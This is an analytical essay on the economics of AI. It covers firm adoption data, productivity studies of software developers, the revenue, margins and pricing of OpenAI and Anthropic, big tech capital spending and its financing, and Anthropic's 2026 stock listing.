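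AI use is shallow in the Census data too. Among firms that use AI, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to assist with tasks, not to take them over. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* describes a survey in which 44% of small businesses said AI had helped them financially, while 27% said it had had no financial effect so far. Revenue had grown at 68% of the businesses that used AI often and at 37% of those that rarely or never used it, but growing firms may use AI more because they have more work for it.

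### What one company's programmers gained

Software is the best place to look for gains, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it joins the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

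Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using the tools, relative to developers whose use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools, and the rest of the increase came with continued use. When estimated month by month, output was 1.51 times as high after three months and 1.99 times as high after nine.

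The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues believe these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

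Programmers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the code mattered more, with adoption raising output by 44% in repositories begun since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. If that holds elsewhere, banks and other firms with decades-old software will gain less from the same model.

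Because code was written faster, people had more of it to check. The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers made up for the drop in human review. The company did not revert changes more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though slower damage to the code might not show up for years.

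Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. He and colleagues found no increase in the number of review rounds, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated than for human-written code.

### How a large gain shrinks on the way to final output

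Review is one of several stages between writing code and having a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the effect of AI tools at each stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately.

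Demirer and colleagues studied three generations of AI coding tools, which were autocomplete that suggests code as the programmer types, agents that carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, and agents that work alone. Together these tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of related changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions meant for users) by 30%. People may adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which would inflate such estimates. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting increase in commits of only 23%, compared with 109% for supervised agents.

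Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies output at one stage by G, and human effort at the next stage doesn't change, output there is multiplied by:

G_next = [θG^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the elasticity of a stage's output to the previous stage's output before AI arrives. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra output from the previous stage can replace human effort, and the two are complements when σ is below 1. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit the autocomplete data best, so ρ is −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and the formula gives a multiplier of 1.54 for files changed. If the supply of code were unlimited, the first term would vanish and the multiplier would be 0.25^(−1/3), or only 1.59.

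Applying the formula repeatedly gives the two model columns below. All figures are percentage increases.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Unlimited code, model | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 228 (assumed) | No limit | 741 |
| Files changed | 51 | 54 | 59 | 187 |
| Commits | 36 | 30 | 32 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 19 | 20 | 65 |
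| Projects worked on | 14 | 13 | 14 | 26 |
| Releases | 10 | 9 | 9 | 20 |

In the model, going from about three times as much code to an unlimited amount adds less than half a percentage point to releases, so better code writing alone would add little more finished software. Supervised agents did better because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The model assumes that developers don't move time from writing to reviewing, although they do, and Demirer and colleagues treat the fitted values as suggestive. But it implies that the economic value of the next AI model depends more on whether people can trust it to test, review and release software than on how much code it can write.

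The gains shrink again when software reaches the public. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store for which Demirer and colleagues had usage data. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where much of the benefit could lie.

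The two studies also differ on why gains grow over time. He and colleagues find that output rises with a developer's accumulated use, but they could not separate this from the release of better models during the same months. Demirer and colleagues find that among people who adopted Claude Code as soon as it came out, the gain was level for months and then jumped when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change, showed no such increase. This suggests that better models are the main cause, at least among enthusiasts. The cause matters because if models stopped improving, growth from experience would continue for a while, but growth from better models would stop.

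### Room to grow, or a limit on what customers will pay?

Shallow use might mean that most of the growth is still to come, or that customers have already found the few tasks they will pay for. The two cases look much alike in the first few years, but delayed growth would slow the investment cycle, while a limit on willingness to pay would permanently lower the elasticity of revenue to capability.

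Adoption by more firms leaves only moderate room for growth. About a quarter of American firms use AI, so full adoption would multiply the number of users by about four. Revenue would grow by less, because the firms that have yet to adopt are mostly small. Firms do seem to be following through on their plans to use AI. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares firms' expectations with what they did later. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% were using it.

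Depth of use can grow much further. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Some of the increase came from programmers switching from Cursor, a rival tool whose cost is excluded from these figures, but a twentyfold rise in nine months is far more than new customers alone could provide. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19.

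The spending could still be worthwhile for the company. If an engineer costs, say, $15,000 a month, AI pays for itself once it raises the value of the engineer's work by about 6%. The 20% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found for supervised agents would easily cover the bill if the additional releases are worth as much as the earlier ones. The flat usage in the app stores is a reason to doubt that they are.

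Small businesses seem to have limited willingness to pay for AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 63% of owners who use AI do so every day, yet 73% either use free tools or spend less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Slow adoption does not explain this low spending, since these owners already use AI often. More of them might pay for agents that complete whole jobs, which only 18% use so far.

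For large firms outside software, the evidence still fits either explanation. Most firms that use AI keep it to three or fewer business functions, which could reflect a limit or the early part of the J-curve, when costs come before profits. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms with broader use do better commercially, but this may only mean that successful firms can afford more AI. In the software company, most of the gain arrived within nine months. Other industries may need longer to reorganise, but if most large firms still confine AI to a few functions after two or three more years, delay will no longer be a good explanation.

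## Revenue: falling prices, growing use and who keeps the value

Whether heavier use brings a developer more money depends on how the developer charges. Businesses that connect their own software to a model usually pay per token, a unit of text that can be a short word or part of a longer one. If they double their use at the same price, their bill doubles. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so they pay more for extra use only if they reach a limit and move to a more expensive plan.

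The developer bears the cost of every request in both cases. Suppose a million tokens cost $2 to process. A $20 subscriber who uses 3 million tokens a month leaves the developer $14, but one who uses 15 million costs it $10 more than they pay. AI agents make such heavy use more common, because an agent may process far more text than its user types or reads. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites OpenAI data showing that firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as many output tokens by March 2026. These firms were on subscriptions, so their bills need not have risen nearly as fast.

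Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging per token. In 2025, usage-based sales brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*. In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based revenue was $24.2 billion higher than a year earlier and subscription revenue was $6.5 billion higher, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

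OpenAI's revenue came mainly from ChatGPT subscriptions in 2024, but businesses now account for a growing share. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI's advertising business had reached a revenue run rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to Axios's *OpenAI says ads biz reached $1B revenue run rate* (2026). That is about $1 a year for each weekly user who doesn't pay.

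### What it costs to serve customers

A developer's gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Anthropic's was minus 94% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), so it spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar of revenue. In October 2026 it told investors that the margin had reached 85%, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. The two figures may be based on slightly different definitions, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

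Anthropic also reported a "compute margin" of more than 40%, the share of revenue left after paying for all its computing power and related infrastructure. Serving customers takes about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, so roughly 45 cents goes on other computing, presumably in large part training and experiments. Anthropic's figure can't be compared with OpenAI's compute margin, which deducts only the cost of running models for paying users. OpenAI's margin was 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI 'Compute Margin' Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* (2025).

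The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* puts the cost of running OpenAI's models at $3.77 billion in 2024, slightly more than its entire revenue that year. OpenAI has not confirmed the leaked figures, but they could be consistent with its margin of about 52% on paying users. At that margin, paying users would have cost about $1.8 billion to serve, and free users could account for much of the rest.

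### Sales up to the third quarter of 2026

Run rates and booked revenue can differ greatly at a fast-growing company, so the table separates them. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Measure | Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked revenue | 2024 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Booked revenue | 2025 | Over 12 (mid-year forecast) | 4.6 |
| Booked revenue | First quarter of 2026 | About 5.7 | 4.7 |
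| Booked revenue | Second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Booked revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | About 10 | 17.0 |
| Run rate | May–June 2025 | 10 | 3 |
| Run rate | July–August 2026 | Over 40 | Over 65 |
| Run rate | September 2026 | Almost 50 | 71 |
| Run rate | October 2026 | Not reported | 81 |

Anthropic's quarterly figures come from its amended prospectus, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) summarises. The exact third-quarter figure is $16.96 billion, 47% above the second quarter's. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) gives the two latest run rates from the same filing. OpenAI does not publish accounts, so its quarterly figures come from people who have seen what it tells investors, one of whom is cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The estimate for OpenAI's first quarter is calculated from the 18%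 second-quarter growth reported in Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. The older figures for both companies are mostly from Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. OpenAI's run rate of $10 billion in June 2025 left out licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-off deals, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reaches $10B in annual recurring revenue as ChatGPT adoption accelerates* (2025).

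The two companies' combined revenue grew by about 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third. OpenAI's growth sped up, but Anthropic's slowed by more.

The sum is approximate because the companies count some sales differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes a customer who pays a cloud company $100 to use a model. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI books only its own share of some such sales. Switching to OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6–10%, according to a source familiar with its finances. Its third-quarter revenue would then be $15.3–15.9 billion, still more than 1.5 times OpenAI's.

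A larger discrepancy concerns OpenAI alone. In late September Axios put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, which is hard to reconcile with third-quarter sales of $10 billion. A $70 billion run rate means about $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI sold that much in September, it sold only $4.2 billion in July and August together, less per month than in the second quarter. Sales would have had to fall and then almost triple within a month. A $50 billion run rate would mean sales of about $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in each of the two earlier months, which is steep but believable growth.

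OpenAI has since told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The article's source attributes the higher earlier estimate mainly to an attempt to match Anthropic's way of counting. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* instead says that investors added reported growth of 70% to an August run rate of $40 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) also gives a figure of $70 billion, but as a projection for the end of 2026.

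If OpenAI's partners keep about 16% of each sale, as Anthropic's do, their fees cannot explain the difference between $50 billion and $70 billion. Even if OpenAI sold everything through partners on those terms, adding the fees would raise $50 billion to only $60 billion. A $70 billion total would have to include sales from which OpenAI receives little or nothing. Only the $50 billion figure fits OpenAI's booked revenue.

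Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on large customers. Its five biggest accounted for a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September, though none exceeded 10%, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Those five averaged about $1.7 billion each. The research firm Sacra reports that 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the past year supplied 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller ones supplied the rest. On average, the larger customers spent roughly $2.2 million each and the smaller ones roughly $230.

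Existing customers account for much of the growth. For every $100 customers spent a year earlier, they now spend about $900, including the effect of those who cut back or left, according to The Indian Express. Total revenue rose about thirteenfold, so if that measure covers the whole customer base, about two-thirds of the increase came from existing customers spending more. This spending can also fall quickly. Many customers have no long-term contract, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes the risk that businesses will rebel against the cost.

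### What a price cut does to revenue

Whether cheaper tokens bring in more revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If this elasticity is a constant ε, use varies as P^(−ε) and revenue as P^(1 − ε), where P is the price. If the price falls tenfold and the elasticity is 1.5, use rises about 32-fold and revenue about 3.2-fold. If the elasticity is 0.8, use still rises about 6.3-fold, but revenue falls by about 37%.

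Revenue can grow much faster than the money available to reinvest. Suppose a developer cuts its price from $10 to $1 per million tokens while its serving cost falls only from $4 to $0.80. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, use grows about 32 times and revenue more than triples. But the margin per million tokens shrinks from $6 to $0.20, so gross profit rises only about 5%.

Efficiency gains can therefore strengthen or weaken the investment cycle. If better algorithms cut serving costs by 1% and competition forces developers to pass on the whole saving, revenue changes by about (ε − 1)%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Revenue rises by 0.5% at an elasticity of 1.5 and falls by 0.2% at 0.8. When demand is inelastic, a discovery that makes existing models cheaper reduces the industry's revenue, and developers need new capabilities to make up the loss.

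Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper can differ widely because they track different prices. Suppose the best model costs $10 per million tokens and a year later a small model can match it for $1. Meanwhile, a customer moves to the new best model, which also costs $10 per million tokens but uses three times as many tokens per task. The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen by 90%, the price of the best model hasn't changed, and the customer's cost per task has tripled. Revenue depends on what customers pay after they switch models. Peterson cites posts reporting that the average price per token on the cloud platform Vercel levelled off in one monthly report in mid-2026 and fell 13.6% in the next.

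Data from the same platform give a rough idea of how use and price move together. From June to July 2026, OpenAI's token volume there nearly doubled, but the value of those tokens at published prices rose only about 15%, so the average price fell by roughly 42%. The ratio of the logarithm of the rise in use to the logarithm of the fall in price is about 1.25. If some customers came from rivals, this ratio overstates how much a general price cut would increase use. The average price may also have fallen only because customers chose OpenAI's cheaper models.

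Comparing companies that sell access to the same open-source models is a cleaner test because the product is constant. Peterson cites December 2025 work by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng, which finds that some customers quickly switch to a cheaper provider. This is evidence about competition between sellers, which can be intense even when total demand hardly responds to price. For example, if five providers each sell 100 units at $1 and one cuts its price by 10%, it might sell 130 units, 25 of them taken from the others. Its revenue would rise by 17%, while the five providers' total revenue would fall from $500 to $492.

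The effect of OpenAI's recent price cuts on demand is also hard to isolate. The company told investors that lower prices on its cheaper models had increased use, according to The Paypers, and its revenue rose by almost half in the quarter. But it released a new flagship model in the same period, and some of its new business may have been taken from Anthropic.

Customers may respond more strongly to price cuts over several years than over several weeks. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model software firms that redesign their products when tokens get cheaper. The firms let agents reason for longer, remember more and use more tools, so each task uses more tokens. Under the model's assumptions, demand becomes so elastic that industry revenue rises as prices fall. The paper's simulations contain only the mechanisms in the theory, so they illustrate the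 result but don't test it.

### Why greater efficiency may not save compute

Efficiency gains reduce the need for chips only if the price elasticity of demand is below the same threshold of 1. If each token takes a tenth of the compute and its price also falls to a tenth, an elasticity of 1.5 leads to 32 times the use, which requires 3.2 times the compute. At an elasticity of 0.8, use grows to only 6.3 times its former level, so compute use falls to 0.63 of what it was.

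In early 2025 many commentators expected the second outcome. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a strong model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, so they concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises its total consumption. Epoch AI, a research organisation, agreed that spending would rise but thought the paradox was a poor argument for it. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total energy use, and AI might follow the same pattern.

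In the essay's argument, cheaper AI takes a larger share of the economy if it substitutes well for other things people pay for, above all human labour, because it draws spending away from them. Its share shrinks as it gets cheaper if it mainly complements them. Better algorithms also make large training runs more attractive, because the same compute yields a stronger model. Epoch AI calls this the performance effect and distinguishes it from the access effect, which lets more developers match a level of capability that others have already reached. Techniques that only make existing models cheaper to copy mostly have the access effect, and they give the leading developers much less reason to buy more chips.

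The essay's evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during years of rapid algorithmic progress. This shows that efficiency gains did not stop spending from growing. It is weaker evidence that they caused the growth, because investors' expectations also rose over those years.

Ordinary computing shows how such growth can end. The cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, and spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000. Spending then fell as a share of GDP, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Someone who already has a mobile phone has little use for a second, and Epoch AI accepts that demand for chatbots could reach a similar limit.

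The essay's forecast of much higher spending therefore depends on AI opening up new kinds of work. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so AI that could do any worker's job might justify a hundredfold increase in hardware spending. The market is not yet saturated. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled and Anthropic's rose about twelvefold.

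### How competition passes the value to customers

A developer can create a lot of value but keep little of it when competitors offer models that are nearly as good. Suppose a customer values a piece of work at $100 when the best model does it and $80 when a slightly weaker one does, and either model costs $5 to run. If many companies offer the weaker model, competition drives its price down to about $5, so a customer who uses it gains $75. The owner of the best model can then charge no more than $25, which leaves the owner with $20 of the $95 of value the model creates. If the weaker model catches up, the owner keeps almost nothing.

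The weaker model can be an open-weight one, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that any company with suitable chips can run it and sell access. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. If a closed model cost $2 billion to develop and lost its whole advantage after four months, its owner would have to earn $500 million a month above serving costs to recover the money. With a two-year lead, about $83 million a month would be enough.

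In 2025, according to Silicon UK, the investment firm Bond Capital warned that language models looked like "commodity businesses with venture-scale burn". Some evidence is consistent with that warning. A July 2026 Vercel report, cited by Peterson, found that open-weight models made up 29% of volume on Vercel's platform. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* links Anthropic's slower growth partly to cheaper models, many of them Chinese.

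Anthropic's gross margin of 85% is strong evidence that AI models have not gone far toward becoming a commodity, since a seller of a commodity could not charge more than six times its serving cost. Customers may stay because switching takes work, or because a few months' lead matters a great deal in tasks such as programming. Peterson adds that running an open-weight model still takes computing infrastructure and software to serve customers, and that developers of open-weight models could stop publishing their best ones if they caught up. But Anthropic's margin is an average across its sales, and it could fall quickly if rivals matched its best model.

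Competition can also raise developers' investment while lowering the profits that would pay for it. In Zhang and Zhang's model, each new release makes rivals' older models less valuable, so even the leader must invest to keep its position. This can last only as long as investors cover the shortfall.

Cloud companies also take a share. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, or $2.16 billion, through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces and paid about $351 million in fees on them. Business Standard notes that Amazon and Google, which are also Anthropic's investors and suppliers, sell competing models and can see its prices. Anthropic counts the fees as a sales expense, so they don't reduce its gross margin.

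### Is selling tokens enough?

Peterson calculates how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify the prices investors paid in early 2026, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Peterson assumes that free cash flow starts at minus 10% of revenue, rises steadily to a mature level over ten years, and then grows by 2% a year forever. Peterson then finds the year-ten revenue at which these cash flows, discounted at the return investors require, add up to the valuation.

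With a required return of 15% and a mature margin of 25%, OpenAI would need revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten to justify its valuation. That revenue would yield $330 billion in cash, which would grow to $337 billion the following year. Dividing $337 billion by 0.13, the required return minus the growth rate, gives a value of about $2.6 trillion in year ten. Discounted to the present, this is worth about $640 billion, so three-quarters of OpenAI's valuation comes from cash it would earn after the first ten years.

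The two companies' combined required revenue is much lower under more favorable assumptions. The last column compares it with a hypothetical $5 trillion in world spending on AI software and services in 2036.

| Valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Required return and mature margin | Combined revenue in year ten | Share of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion and $965 billion | 15% and 25% | $2.79 trillion | 56% |
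| $852 billion and $965 billion | 10% and 40% | $0.73 trillion | 15% |
| $1.43 trillion and $2 trillion | 15% and 25% | $5.37 trillion | 107% |
| $1.43 trillion and $2 trillion | 10% and 40% | $1.41 trillion | 28% |

The higher valuations are close to recent ones. Anthropic ended its first day of trading in November worth about $1.8 trillion, counting all stock options and similar rights, according to The Paypers.

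Subscriptions could supply only a small part of these sums. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in $52.8 billion a year. Even under the more favorable assumptions, OpenAI would need another $295 billion from customers who pay per token, which is about seven times its annualized third-quarter revenue from all sources. This is possible, but per-token sales would have to grow enormously while margins stayed high despite competition.

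Peterson therefore looks for other income in the companies' public announcements. OpenAI has proposed licensing deals and payments that depend on results, and it owns stakes in service businesses. A consulting business the size of Accenture would produce only about 3% of the cash OpenAI would need under the harsher assumptions. A share in discoveries could be worth more, but developers must negotiate it. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, and Ginkgo began selling a product based on the work. Neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share.

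Peterson cannot tell whether investors are counting on such income, and the required revenue varies almost fourfold depending on assumptions that nobody can yet check. But the calculation shows why a developer might want to sell finished work. A company that does the work itself can charge for the result, though its margin may be lower because it must also pay for people and equipment. Customers can also start building their own models, as the robot maker Figure did when it dropped OpenAI in 2025, so any gains from AI in its robots now stay with Figure.

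## Where the money for AI comes from

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the computing equipment that AI developers rent. Their combined capital spending was roughly $250 billion in 2024 and, by Tom's Hardware's count, $410 billion in 2025. Their latest plans for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion, nearly three times the 2024 total. Until 2026 they could cover this spending from the profits of advertising, online retail and business software, but by autumn of that year only Microsoft still could.

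| Company | Capex planned for 2026 ($ billion) | What the company expects in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | Cloud sales growth of over 40% |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | Significantly higher capex |
| Microsoft | 170 | A further rise in the first half |
| Meta | 135–145 | No budget yet, but aggressive investment |

These plans don't all cover the same kinds of spending. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Meta counts repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that work much like buying equipment on credit (Meta, 2026). Microsoft's capex in the third quarter was $45.2 billion, but it spent only $39 billion on property and equipment, according to *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (The Straits Times, 2026). Leases presumably explain most of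 the difference.

JPMorgan expects AI-related capital spending worldwide to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. The bank expects quarterly growth to slow sharply after that, and spending may level off by early 2028. Oracle, a smaller cloud company that has also spent heavily on AI, expects its capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

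### When spending overtakes cash from operations

The next table shows how much of its spending each company could cover with cash from its own business. The operating cash figures for Microsoft and Alphabet are estimates, calculated as free cash flow plus capital spending.

| Company and period | Cash from operations ($ billion) | Capital spending ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Spending per dollar of operating cash |
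|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, third quarter of 2026 | About 58 | 39 | 18.6 | $0.68 |
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | $1.06 |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | About 42 | Over 51 | −9.1 | $1.21 |
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | $1.25 |

Amazon's row covers four quarters because the company reports free cash flow as a 12-month total, so comparing its −$42.4 billion with Alphabet's −$9.1 billion exaggerates the gap between them. Amazon's previous figure was −$7.6 billion, according to advertising.gr's *Amazon* (2026). If that was also a 12-month total, the third quarter of 2026 was about $35 billion worse than the third quarter of 2025, which it replaced in the total. Amazon's free cash flow had averaged $3.7 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025, so the latest quarter's outflow was probably around $30 billion, the largest of the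 four.

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to The Standard. Microsoft's was still positive in the third quarter but 28% lower than a year earlier. Microsoft's finance chief expects it to stay positive (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*).

Amazon (2026) reports that its cash from operations rose by 29% in a year, or $37.6 billion, while its net spending on property and equipment rose by 82%, or $94.8 billion. It spent about $2.50 more for every extra dollar its operations brought in. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumes a much smaller response, in which spending rises by the same percentage as income. Amazon can keep increasing its spending this much faster than its income only while it has savings to use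 up or outsiders willing to fund the difference.

If the third quarter was typical, the four companies' operations together generate roughly $700 billion in cash a year, slightly less than their planned capex for 2026. Capex therefore uses up about all of that cash before any dividends or share repurchases. Microsoft returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the quarter, more than half its free cash flow, according to its *FY27 Q1*. Further growth in spending has to come from faster growth in operating cash, lower payments to shareholders, outside money or savings, such as the $82 billion in cash and securities that Meta still had at the end of September.

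China's largest internet companies are also spending more cash than their operations generate. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan on capex in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, and its free cash flow was −69 billion yuan, or about −$9.7 billion. That outflow was larger than Alphabet's, although Tencent has less than a third of Alphabet's revenue. City News Service attributes the outflow partly to computing power that Tencent paid for in advance. Alibaba's free cash flow was −34.5 billion yuan.

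### Bonds, leases, private credit and shares

A company that sells bonds promises fixed interest and repayment on a set date, whether or not the equipment it buys makes money. City News Service reports that JPMorgan expects the big AI companies to sell $368 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, on public markets in 2026 and $450 billion in 2027.

Under JPMorgan's forecast, capex would grow by almost $700 billion in 2027, while annual bond sales would grow by only $82 billion. The two forecasts may cover different companies, and some new bonds replace old ones. Even so, most of the additional money would have to come from somewhere other than public investment-grade bonds. Operating cash would have to grow extraordinarily fast to cover the rest alone.

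Private credit could supply part of the money for AI. These are loans that investment funds make directly to companies, so the borrower doesn't have to sell bonds to the public. A fund might lend $8 billion to a new company that exists only to own one data centre, while other investors put in $2 billion. A cloud company then signs a long lease, and the rent repays the loan. The cloud company gets the computing capacity without borrowing $10 billion itself, but it must pay the rent even if its AI customers leave.

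A company usually records a long lease as a liability only once the lease begins, and until then discloses it in the notes to its accounts. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not yet begun, according to UDN. It had also committed itself to $924 billion of future purchases. Together these come to more than $1 trillion, at least five times its planned capex for 2026. Although these commitments are not loans and Alphabet will pay them over several years, they leave it less able to cut spending if demand falls.

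Published totals for AI-related borrowing in 2026 range from $218 billion to $419 billion. Differences in coverage can easily produce a gap of that size. JPMorgan's $368 billion excludes private credit, bonds from companies with weaker ratings, and leases. In the data-centre example above, counting only cloud companies' bonds would give zero, counting all loans would give $8 billion, and including lease commitments might give over $10 billion. Adding the last two figures would count the same building twice, because the rent repays the loan. A total through September will also be lower than a full-year forecast.

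Selling shares avoids fixed payments, but existing owners give up part of the company. At Meta, it could also weaken founder Mark Zuckerberg's control. The board has therefore approved a new class of non-voting shares, which Meta plans to establish in January 2027 and list on Nasdaq after issuing them. Meta will first give shareholders one new share for each share they own. Like a stock split, this raises no money, but Meta can later sell more of the new shares without reducing anyone's voting power. Meta lists raising capital first among its reasons for the change and cites the scale of investment that AI requires.

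Oracle, by contrast, has promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through its 2030 fiscal year, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. If it keeps that promise, it will have to fund most of its later growth from its own sales.

### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Shares in Anthropic, an AI developer, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the biggest initial public offering in history. The company first sought $70–78 a share, then raised the price to $83, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

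Reports of the amount raised differ by almost $40 billion because they include different parts of the deal. The first 980 million shares brought in $81.3 billion. The banks that managed the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Seven of the industry's suppliers separately bought $26.0 billion of shares at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock, according to Anthropic (2026). The company received $117.6 billion before fees, about three and a half times its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

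Estimates of Anthropic's value also vary depending on what is counted. At the closing price on the first day of trading, the shares already issued were worth $1.3 trillion. Including stock options and similar rights brings the total to $1.8 trillion, which raises the ratio of the company's value to its sales by over a third.

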